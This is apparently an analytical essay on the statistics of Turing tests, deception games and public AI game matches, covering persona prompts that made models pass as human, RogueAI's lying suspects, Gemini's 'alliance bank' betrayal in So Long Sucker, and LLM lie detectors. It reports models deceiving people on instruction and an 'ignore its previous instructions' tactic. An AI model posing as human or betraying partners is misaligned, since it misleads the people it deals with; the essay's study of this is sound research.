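The matching rule used wins and losses and ignored the player's history, so on its own it would have matched Dragon with players in their second or third game as readily as with players in their first. Timing probably explains much of the difference. November was already a leading prompt in the first version of Jones and Bergen's paper, which doesn't list Dragon. Dragon therefore most likely arrived in a later batch and was ahead when a large group of new players reached the site. At least 36% of all players had their first game as interrogator against Dragon.

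November's record over time fits this account. In the first version of the paper, it had played 140 games, 69 of them players' first games, and passed in 40%. The later version adds 306 games with the same persona, but only 18 of these were players' first games. If the later totals include the earlier games, as they seem to, November passed in just over a quarter of the added ones.

Over all games, Dragon's pass rate is 19 points higher than November's. Over first games alone, it is 8 points higher. Suppose regulars are harder to fool than newcomers by the same amount, d, whichever prompt they face. Regulars played 80.5% of November's games and 17.1% of Dragon's, so

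19 = 8 + (0.805 − 0.171) × d

and d comes to about 17 points. If regulars really were that much harder to fool, the mix of players would explain 11 of the 19 points and the prompts only 8.

The 8-point gap in first games has a margin of error of about 11 points, because November had so few first games. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19. So the prompts may be equally good, or Dragon may be better by the full 19 points, in which case d would be close to zero. The interval for the gap over all games is much narrower, about 14 to 24 points, but that gap depends partly on who was playing.

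Restricting the comparison to first games removes the effects of practice on the site and of quitting between games. The comparison still isn't an experiment, because the newcomers who talked to November mostly arrived earlier than those who talked to Dragon, and they may have come from different parts of social media or had less experience with chatbots. The first-game data also leave out people who closed the window before giving a verdict.

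Because the matching rule was random, every player who met an AI at a given moment had the same chance of getting each witness, whether they were a newcomer or a regular. If the site had recorded those chances, the researchers could also have compared witnesses by weighting each game by the inverse of its witness's chance, so that a game against a witness with a one-in-ten chance counted ten times. This would have evened out the mix of players for witnesses that were available together. Weighting can't help with the months before Dragon existed, because there are no Dragon games from those months to weight.

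### Which comparisons hold

The 44-point gap between ELIZA and human witnesses is too large for player experience to explain. Even if ELIZA had met only regulars and the humans only newcomers, a 17-point difference between the two crowds would explain less than half of it. In fact, ELIZA seems to have done worse against newcomers. In the first version, it passed in 16% of its 32 first games and, by subtraction, in about 39% of the other 28. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that d may not be the same for every witness, and that giving ELIZA Dragon's crowd of newcomers would not close the 28-point gap between them.

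The finding that Dragon passed less often than humans also holds. In the first version, human witnesses passed in 64% of first games and 63% of all games, so the interrogator's experience hardly affected their pass rate. Dragon faced mostly new interrogators, who were probably easier to fool. Some human witnesses also pretended to be AIs, which lowered the human score. Both factors make the 16-point gap smaller than it would be with a more typical mix of players and with witnesses who all tried to seem human.

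The evidence that GPT-4 passes more often than GPT-3.5 is weaker than it looks from the headline pass rates. Games with the best GPT-4 prompt differed from the GPT-3.5 games in prompt, batch and players as well as model. The fairest comparison uses two prompts in the first version that ran on both models. GPT-4 passed in 19% of games with one prompt and 25% with the other, compared with 5% and 14% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 played only 21 games with each prompt.

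Most of the ranking among GPT-4 prompts has the same problem as the comparison between Dragon and November. A prompt's place depends on when the team released it, how many regular players it was matched with and whether chance lowered its score in early games. Only the largest gaps clearly reflect differences between the prompts, such as the gap between Sierra's 41% and the 6% of a prompt called Foxtrot in the first version, and even Foxtrot's score is based on only 17 games.

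The score of the prompt from Human or Not? probably also depends on who was playing. In the first version, the prompt passed in 6 of 21 first games and 2 of 21 later ones.

Dragon's 49.7% pass rate is best read as a result about newcomers. Under the 17-point estimate, Dragon would have passed about 53% of the time against first-time interrogators and 35% against regulars. With November's mix of players, the same prompt would have passed about 39% of the time.

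## Turing tests run as controlled experiments, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Jones and Bergen tested a slightly modified version of the Dragon prompt from turingtest.live in a controlled study of 500 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played once, and the researchers randomly assigned interrogators to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. They excluded people who said they had used the website before. They also delayed the AI games to match the usual wait for a human partner, so that a quick start would not reveal the AI.

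GPT-4 passed in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and humans in 67%. The rates for ELIZA and humans were almost the same as on the public site. GPT-3.5 had passed in only 20% of games there, but in the experiment, where it had the same prompt as GPT-4, it trailed GPT-4 by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 14. Much of GPT-4's 30-point lead on the site therefore probably came from its prompt and its players.

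Interrogators could distinguish GPT-4 from a human slightly better than chance, although the paper's title says people cannot. They answered "AI" for 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses and 33% of the humans, a statistically significant difference that gives a d′ of 0.34. The title's claim rests on comparing the 54% of GPT-4 witnesses judged human with a chance rate of 50%. Because each game had only one witness, that comparison depends on how readily people answer "human".

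### A human and an AI side by side

Turing's three-player format removes this problem because the interrogator chats with a human and an AI at the same time and has to say which is the human. An interrogator who guesses blindly will pick the AI as the human half the time, however suspicious they are. The AI's score is its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human.

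The interrogator can also compare the AI with a real person instead of an imagined one. By the standard signal detection formula, a d′ of 0.34 means interrogators would have picked the human over GPT-4 in nearly 60% of such games. GPT-4 would have failed with a win rate of about 40%, although its 54% in the one-witness format counted as a pass.

Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. The study covers 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, in random order.

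The researchers sorted the AI witnesses into four groups, and every interrogator met one from each. Everyone was therefore due to face both OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same persona prompt. This prevented the kind of uneven matching that separated Dragon from November. Interrogators did not learn after each round whether they had been right, so they had less opportunity to improve with practice.

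Jones and Bergen also preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they could not choose a definition of "passing" after seeing the scores. They had picked the persona prompt in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models. They then tested it in new games, so that chance high scores in the trial could not inflate the final result.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All | Games |
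|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test, gave it the rules and recent news, and instructed it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. This doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

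Jones and Bergen argue that the models' pass still counts even though they needed a persona, since every AI system, including ELIZA, relies on human instructions of some kind. They concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human.

### Why the study needed ELIZA

The main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the models with personas. This is hard to prove because interrogators who clicked at random would also give every AI a win rate of 50%. ELIZA again served as the manipulation check. It won significantly fewer than half its games in both groups, so the interrogators were not all guessing.

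ELIZA's 23% win rate is a fairly loose check on random guessing. If some interrogators chose at random and the rest always spotted ELIZA, that rate would mean 46% of its games were decided by random guesses. The real share is probably lower, because some people had reasons for choosing ELIZA, including one who wrote that an AI would not be so rude.

An AI can also pass because it has played too few games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, or 42%. This was not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09), so it technically passed in that group. If it had won 42% of four times as many games, the result would have been significantly below 50% and it would have failed.

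Random clicking pulls the win rate towards 50%, and a small sample makes a difference harder to detect, so neither problem can produce a win rate significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups, and the 95% interval for its win rate across all games runs from about 67% to 78%. Each interrogator was due to meet it only once, so a few frequent players could not have dominated the result.

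But a win rate of 73% means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the humans, since reversing every verdict would have made the interrogators right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another in the same game. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

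### Undergraduates and Prolific workers

Random assignment made the comparison between AI witnesses fair, but the results still depended on whom the researchers recruited. Using the same persona, Llama won 45% of its games against undergraduates and 65% against Prolific workers. The 95% interval for that gap is about 7 to 32 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. All six AI witnesses did worse against the undergraduates.

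Llama's overall 56% is therefore an average over one mix of judges. Prolific workers judged slightly more than half of its games. If they had judged less than a quarter, its overall win rate would have been below 50%. GPT-4.5's result depends less on the mix, since it beat the human witnesses in both groups.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but this doesn't explain their advantage, because they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies the researchers compared. The human witnesses were students too, so they may also have been better at proving that they were human. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be undergraduates, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

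### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen preregistered a replication with 205 new Prolific participants. All 396 games had to run for a full 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Interrogators again did no better than chance against GPT-5 and Llama. The evidence that GPT-5 beat the humans was borderline (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple tests).

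Llama and ELIZA are the only witnesses that played in both versions. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate was 9 points lower in the longer games, and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Either drop could be due to chance, but the extra time may have helped interrogators a little. GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% GPT-4.5 had scored with Prolific workers. The model, the longer games or a more suspicious public could explain that gap, because all three changed together.

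### Repeating the test without GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen switched to GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API, which developers and researchers use to run models, on 14 July 2025. The PNAS paper appeared ten months later. Paying ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 scheduled its removal there for 27 June 2026. Ordinary access has ended, though the company says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

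Jones and Bergen ran the replacement, GPT-5, under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which does not identify a dated snapshot. OpenAI shut that model down too, on 23 July 2026, and scheduled the GPT-4 snapshot from the 2024 study for shutdown that October. Anyone with enough computing power can still run Llama 3.1, because Meta released its weights.

Jones and Bergen published the data, code and transcripts, so other researchers can check the analysis of GPT-4.5's games. But they cannot easily collect new games to learn how the model would do against experts, or against people with another year or two of practice with chatbots. Repeating the test with a newer model and the same prompt would show whether AI can still pass, but not whether the 73% was right.

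New judges can still read the old conversations. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) gave 50 people transcripts of one-witness Turing tests. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, a difference that was not significant. In an earlier version of the experiment, readers did 16 points worse than the interrogators, but the two groups came from different populations. Rereading could therefore show whether new judges reach the same verdicts on GPT-4.5, but not how GPT-4.5 would answer questions it wasn't asked at the time.

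### Longer games in New Zealand and Finland

Models have passed some controlled tests, but GPT-4-Turbo failed the one reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). In three-player games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified the model. The games lasted 14 minutes on average, and the researchers criticise the usual five-minute limit as a misreading of Turing.

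They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. They interpret Turing as saying that a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than they do in that game. Interrogators identified the man only 43% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. Their benchmark does not explain the disagreement with Jones and Bergen, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, which is below the 43% benchmark.

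Game length probably doesn't explain it either. For tests scored against 50%, Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes, and Jones and Bergen's 15-minute replication falls within that range. The prompts are a more likely cause. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, while the successful persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues regard such personas as social engineering and compare the 2024 persona to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose creators presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its mistakes.

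In a Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the setup to a model and asked it to write a suitable persona prompt. They used that prompt with ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected Finnish judges to identify the model, partly because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English, and they preregistered that prediction.

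At the end of their games, 17 Finnish judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Among the 33 who decided, 52% were right, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 69%, so the study is too small to rule out that Finnish judges can spot the model two times in three.

Attrition adds to the uncertainty, because only 36 of the 66 people who registered finished. If the other 30 had finished too, the share of correct final verdicts could have been anywhere from 26%, if all of them judged wrongly, to 71%, if all judged correctly. Segersven and Henttonen do not expect the finishers to differ much from everyone who registered, but they could not check because they had not linked the games to the demographic answers.

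The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they contained fewer exchanges than the 15-minute games in the United States. Each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and the typical judge asked only five questions. The study is therefore a weak test of whether people can detect an AI over a long conversation.

It also did not include ELIZA as a check that the judges could recognise a weak AI. The judges' written reasons partly make up for this. In 23 assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges clicking at random would not have been wrong so consistently, so these judges were following a clue that the model could imitate.

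### What passing measures

Turing argued that if people cannot tell a machine's conversation from a human's, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Temtsin and colleagues accept his imitation game as a criterion for thinking and say that GPT-4-Turbo failed it. Jones and Bergen report that models passed the test but are reluctant to treat this as proof of intelligence.

Jones and Bergen's data are evidence against reading the win rate as an intelligence score. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a far simpler program, and the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Some of the most accurate verdicts identified a witness as human because the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness,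 meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

They don't think the models won through superficial tricks alone. They argue that a slip in style can lose a game, but to win, the AI must seem more human than the real person the judge is also talking to. The Finnish results weaken this argument, because judges there saw both answers and still chose the AI's for its colloquial style.

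In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) defends the test as a measure of normal intelligence, which includes making ordinary mistakes. Kabbach expects models such as ChatGPT to fail because their makers aim for exceptional ability. The results without a persona prompt fit that explanation, but the results with one show that a prompt can be enough to overcome the problem. For the Finnish study, the model wrote a prompt stating that the aim is to seem like a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent one.

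Gonçalves (2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*) considers it unfair to Turing's argument to complain that the test rewards fooling people or that passing it teaches nothing about AI. Gonçalves traces these common complaints largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Even if Gonçalves is right about Turing, a verdict based on small talk still doesn't measure reasoning.

Segersven and Henttonen propose that the Turing test measures cultural competence, or whether an AI can pass as a member of a particular community. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. On this view, passing among American students is little evidence that a model would pass among climbers, and each community needs its own test.

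Jones and Bergen's main claim is about substitutability, or whether an AI can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They suggest that these models could already do so in parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. The experiments support this for short chats with strangers, but the interrogators needed only clues about whether the witnesses were human. A customer with a billing problem would also need the AI to fix the problem, and a friend might expect the AI to remember last week's conversation.

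The results bear most directly on deception, because the models had to make someone believe something false. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Jones calling the test "a game about lying for the models". Temtsin and colleagues, who reject the claims that models passed, also think the game could help monitor how well AI can deceive people. The win rate measures how well a model tells one lie that the researchers asked for, so it is not evidence that a model would pose as human without being asked.

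Interrogators who knew more about language models were not significantly better at telling them from humans. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics work or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

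## Games of deception with small public samples

In the Turing tests, every AI witness told the same lie, that it was human. RogueAI and So Long Sucker let models lie about other things, such as who sent an email or how long an alliance will last. Each of these two games produced only a few hundred finished matches, so luck affects the results far more than it did in the Human or Not? data. Unfinished matches also affect the results of both games, but much more in So Long Sucker.

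### Three days at a science festival

Candussio and colleagues ran RogueAI for three days on a shared computer at an Italian science festival. The game had three cases: an offensive email from the festival's own account, the theft of a university's bank passwords, and a break-in by an AI supervillain disguised as a superhero. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the suspects, and the game chose at random which one could lie. Players could ask each suspect up to four questions. The prompts told both copies that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty, so the truthful copy also had to convince the player that it was innocent.

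Players reached a verdict in 415 sessions and picked the deceptive copy in 235 of them, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of about 52% to 61%, so players probably did a little better than guessing. People do about as well at detecting human liars. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite an estimate, based on 24,483 people, of average accuracy four points above chance.

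The interval is calculated as if the 415 verdicts were independent, but they may not be. The game recorded no personal information and allowed replays, so nobody knows how many people gave those verdicts. It also revealed the liar at the end of each session and left the transcript available to read, so a returning player, or a friend who had been watching, could start with some practice. Accounting for repeat players would widen the interval, as at Stranger Chat, but it would have to be about 40% wider to include 50%.

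The average also combines cases with different scores. Players were right 60% of the time about the email, 55% about the passwords and 47% about the superhero. Those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the researchers could identify the case in only 322 sessions. But if the superhero case really is harder, an equally skilled festival crowd that chose it more often would have had a lower average.

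Asking more questions did not seem to help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average. However, players could stop whenever they liked, and someone who had already spotted the liar had less reason to continue. Players who directly accused a suspect were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, but they may have made accusations because they were already stuck.

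### The 52 sessions without a verdict

Visitors started 467 sessions and abandoned 52 of them. As with the unfinished chats at Stranger Chat, the missing verdicts could have moved the score only so far. If r is the share of sessions that reached a verdict and p is the share of those verdicts that were correct, the share correct across all sessions must lie between

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

For RogueAI, counting every missing verdict as wrong gives 235/467 (50.3%), and counting every one as right gives 287/467 (61.5%). The gap always equals the share of missing verdicts, here 11 percentage points.

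*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) traces these worst-case bounds to the statistician William Cochran, who abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defends reporting bounds. It argues that scientists who want the public to trust what they know should be honest about what they don't know, and that a precise figure often depends on assumptions scientists cannot support.

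The bounds hold whatever people's reasons for leaving, provided that the recorded verdicts are accurate and that each abandoned session would have produced one verdict if the visitor had continued. They cover only the sessions that visitors started at this festival, so they exclude everyone who walked past the computer and don't account for random error. Adding the usual margin for random error to each end widens the range to about 46% to 66%.

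The lower bound is also very pessimistic, because it requires all 52 visitors to have chosen the wrong suspect. If all 52 had guessed at random, about half would have been right, and the overall score would have been 55.9%, less than one percentage point below the published figure.

About 35 of the 52 left after asking one question or none. They had seen little or nothing of the suspects' answers, so they probably didn't leave because the liar was hard to spot. Someone who leaves after six questions may be giving up because both suspects sound equally honest. If many players did that, easy sessions would be overrepresented in the remaining verdicts, and the published accuracy would be too high.

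Jiang and Ding show how to use this kind of distinction. If some people left for reasons unrelated to the result they would have had, researchers can drop them and apply the worst case only to the others who left. Leaving out the 35 early quitters narrows RogueAI's bounds to 54.4% (235 of 432) and 58.3% (252 of 432). This assumes that the early quitters would have been as accurate as everyone else, but impatient visitors might also judge less carefully.

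### A classifier with 330 solved cases

Candussio and colleagues also searched the transcripts for clues that players had missed. They counted the words, question marks, ellipses and hedges (such as "forse", Italian for "perhaps") in each suspect's answers. The deceptive copy's answers contained three times as many questions as the truthful copy's and averaged about four fewer words. Hedges appeared in 30% of the deceptive copy's answers and 17% of the truthful copy's. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each clue a weight and adds them up. It identified the deceptive copy in 75.6% of sessions, 19 percentage points more often than the players did. Question marks were its most useful clue.

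The model was tested by five-fold cross-validation. Its weights were fitted on four-fifths of the sessions, with the correct answers supplied, and tested on the remaining fifth, until every session had been in the test group once. The classifier had therefore learned from about 330 solved cases before it classified a new one, whereas a first-time player had seen none, and nobody had told players to watch for questions or hedges.

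A much simpler rule, which always accuses the suspect who wrote fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. It needs no fitting, but choosing it requires knowing that the liar tends to write less, which the researchers could learn from the labelled transcripts. Its four-point lead over the players could also be luck, since the margin of error for the difference is roughly seven points.

The 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance. It shows that the suspects' answers contained more information about their roles than players used. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that classifiers built on language features sometimes beat human judges, though rarely by enough for researchers to abandon human judgement.

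The classifier may have learned to recognise which prompt a suspect had received, rather than whether the suspect was lying. In all three cases, the deceptive copy's prompt included an instruction to "divert" when the detective asked certain questions, and answering a question with another question is an obvious way to do that. The truthful copy's prompt had no such instruction, and in the email case it even described transparency as the copy's strength. Cross-validation would not reveal whether the classifier relied on these differences, because the training and test sessions used the same three pairs of prompts and the same model.

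von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar problem in detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Developers had often trained these detectors on data in which the prompt alone revealed whether an answer was honest. The researchers built tests in which the true answer was, for example, the one that broke a formatting instruction. Each of the eight existing detectors failed at least one of their three tests, and many seemed to be tracking something other than truth, such as whether the model had obeyed its instructions. For RogueAI, a comparable test would give the truthful copy a reason to dodge questions too, then check whether the classifier still picked the liar.

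The gap is also weak evidence about the limits of human ability, because people can do much better when they know what to look for. Verschuere and colleagues asked people to judge other people's truthful and deceptive written statements. In two studies with 338 participants, some judged honesty using any clues they liked, while others rated only how detailed each statement was. The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and used a cut-off from one study to sort the statements in the other. They sorted 50% to 52% of the statements correctly using the unguided judgements, and 65% to 67% using the ratings of detail. In another of their studies, interviewers who scored detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6 were right about 79% of 44 people.

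A clue can also mislead. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 23% of observers told to look for detail recognised that an interviewee was lying, compared with 43% of those not told to. *I Told You So!* reports that people who knew more of the right verbal clues were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. RogueAI's players might do much better if told that the liar tends to answer questions with questions, but the festival sessions did not test that.

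### So Long Sucker: 535 human wins in 605 games

John Nash and three other game theorists invented So Long Sucker, a board game for four players, in 1950. Players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, and a chip that matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to get one from someone else or drop out, and the last player left wins. Alliances are useful, but they all have to end because only one player can win.

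A developer who posts as lout332 put online a version that pits one person against three language models, and advertised it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The project's write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, covers public games from 19 January to 19 February 2026. Humans won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4%. Their opponents came from six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The write-up treats the 605 games as 605 people, but some people may have played more than once.

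In a four-player game, equally strong players would each win 25% of the time. The AIs held three of the four seats, so their combined win rate of 11.6% should be compared with 75%. Their win rate per seat was about 3.9%.

Beating 25% by this much shows that the people who finished were stronger players than the models they faced. The 25% baseline is a weaker standard than the 50% in RogueAI, where players can beat chance only by working out which suspect is deceptive. In So Long Sucker, a player can win by understanding the rules, counting chips or facing opponents who play badly.

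Most players did not finish. In another 2,900 games, a person played at least one turn but the game never ended. The worst-case bounds for the human win rate are therefore 15% (535 of 3,505) and 98%, a range that includes the 25% reference point. Results like this led Cochran to give up on such bounds.

The write-up argues that quitting did not inflate the win rate, because the human had already been eliminated in only 20 of the unfinished games. But nobody had been eliminated in 98% of those games, so eliminations show very little about who was ahead. A player with one chip left is losing badly but has not been eliminated. The number of chips each player held when play stopped would have been more informative.

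Many people may have left because they didn't understand the game or because it stopped working. In lout332's Hacker News thread, several commenters said they could not follow the rules, and one reported that the game froze when it asked for a donated chip, a bug the developer fixed within hours. If the confused players left, the 88.4% covers people who had already learned a difficult game.

Early quitting again matters less if it is unrelated to how well people would have played. Only 1,117 games reached turn 20. If all 605 completed games were among them, the other 512 were abandoned later. Excluding everyone who left before turn 20, and counting those 512 games as either all losses or all wins, gives a range of 48% to 94%, well above 25%. But this assumes that people who gave up on the rules would have won as often as those who mastered them, which is hard to believe.

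### Winning without catching a lie

The write-up concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on humans. In its main example, Gemini 3 Flash offered to keep another model's chips safe in an "alliance bank", then declared the bank closed and kept them. In about 600 games against humans, the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times. The models tried this trick so rarely that people had little chance to learn to see through it.

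The write-up also counts 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in the games with humans, of which 1,000 are "as promised". A player who has just kept a promise might also say "as promised", so the count doesn't measure how often the models lied or how often people believed them.

There is better evidence that the models played badly. When an AI captured a pile, it targeted another AI 86% of the time. At the start of a game, two of its three opponents were AIs, so random targeting would have produced about 67%. The models spent much of their effort weakening one another, which would help the human even if the human believed everything they said. One commenter in lout332's thread won without negotiating with the models at all. Another said the models kept calling it the player's first move after several turns had passed.

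The comparison with games between AIs is also shaky. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* contrasts Gemini's 70% win rate in the longest of those games with its 3.7% win rate against humans. An earlier version gave the first figure as 90%, based on a total of 162 games instead of 146. Even with a correct figure, the comparison would not isolate deception, because human and AI opponents differ in how well they play as well as in how easily they are fooled.

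Some of the conclusions about individual models rest on very few games. The write-up says that mixed teams of models are harder to beat than three copies of one model, but its best example, a mixed team that held humans to a 60% win rate, played only five games. The next most successful team was three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which held humans to 69% in 13 games.

Qwen3 won 9.4% of the time, the highest rate of the four models compared in the write-up. The write-up attributes this to humans rarely attacking Qwen3, which received only 3.9% of their attacks, compared with 51.1% for Kimi K2. But in the team figures, Qwen3 held only about 6% of the AI seats and Kimi K2 about 55%, so people attacked both models slightly less often than their share of the seats would predict. Qwen3's lead is also based on only about nine wins.

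## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy: AI systems on public servers

A game with a winner avoids one problem with the Turing tests, because the score doesn't depend on how readily people answer "human". Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta each put an AI system on a public server to play such a game.

People often sum up the results as "AI beats humans," which can mean three things. The system may win most of its games against whoever turned up. It may rank high within a particular pool of players. Or it may hold up against a determined opponent who can play it repeatedly to find a weakness. A system can do very well on the first two and badly on the third.

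### OpenAI Five Arena

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five. OpenAI said it knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier one-against-one bot, and it wanted to find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. All games used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 playable heroes.

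*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams in four days and won 99.4% of the games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams.

People abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, some right after the teams picked their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these games as wins because people usually left when they were losing, though a few probably had technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). Counting them all as human wins would lower it to 56%, but that assumption is far less plausible here than for So Long Sucker, where many people seem to have left because they didn't understand the rules.

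Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4% of human players, but 99.4% is the share of games it won. Of the teams that played it, 99.1% never won, and most of those teams made few attempts, since the average team played just over two games.

The bot's losses were unevenly spread. Engadget (2019), in *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days*, reported that one team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget also counted three other teams with three wins in a row, which doesn't quite fit the total of 42 wins, because the 29 teams would then need at least 44.

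Luck can't explain ten wins by one team. The Arena was open for 78 hours, enough for about 100 consecutive 45-minute games. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a team that played all 100 would have had less than one chance in a billion of winning ten. The team was either far stronger than the average visitor or had found something that worked against OpenAI Five.

According to GamesBeat, the first human win came only after 459 games, and teams with at least one win had a win rate of 24%. If that rate covers all their games together, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or an average of six each. Part of the difference between them and other teams would arise regardless of skill, because a team that plays more has more chances to win once. Skill also mattered, as the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's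 bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

### How a rating adjusts for the opponent

OpenAI Five's win rate counts a win over Alpha Red the same as a win over five beginners. A rating system corrects for this by comparing each result with the result it expected. In the Elo system, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A has a rating of 1,800 and B has 1,600, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76.

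After the game, the system changes A's rating by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, A gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. A player's rating levels off once they win about as often as the formula predicts. A program that wins 76% of its games therefore settles near 1,800 if its opponents are rated 1,600, and near 2,400 if they are rated 2,200.

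By this formula, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate would put it about 895 points above its typical opponent in the Arena, or about 795 points without the abandoned games. But the published win rate doesn't show how good the typical opponent was, so neither figure shows where OpenAI Five ranks among Dota 2 players.

### AlphaStar on the European ladder

StarCraft II, a strategy game usually played one against one, already had a ranked league, or ladder, with its own ratings. DeepMind entered its system AlphaStar in the European ladder in 2019. The game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, posted a notice, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, asking players to opt in if they were willing to face AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that most did.

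AlphaStar played under anonymous account names on the StarCraft II ladder, where the normal matchmaking system paired it with opponents. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did when people used their usual mix of strategies. A loss to AlphaStar lowered a player's rating like any other loss, which gave people a reason to play seriously.

AlphaStar lost its anonymity during the test of an intermediate version. Scientific American reported that players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped that test after 50 games, although AlphaStar's rating was still rising, and spread the final version's games over several accounts.

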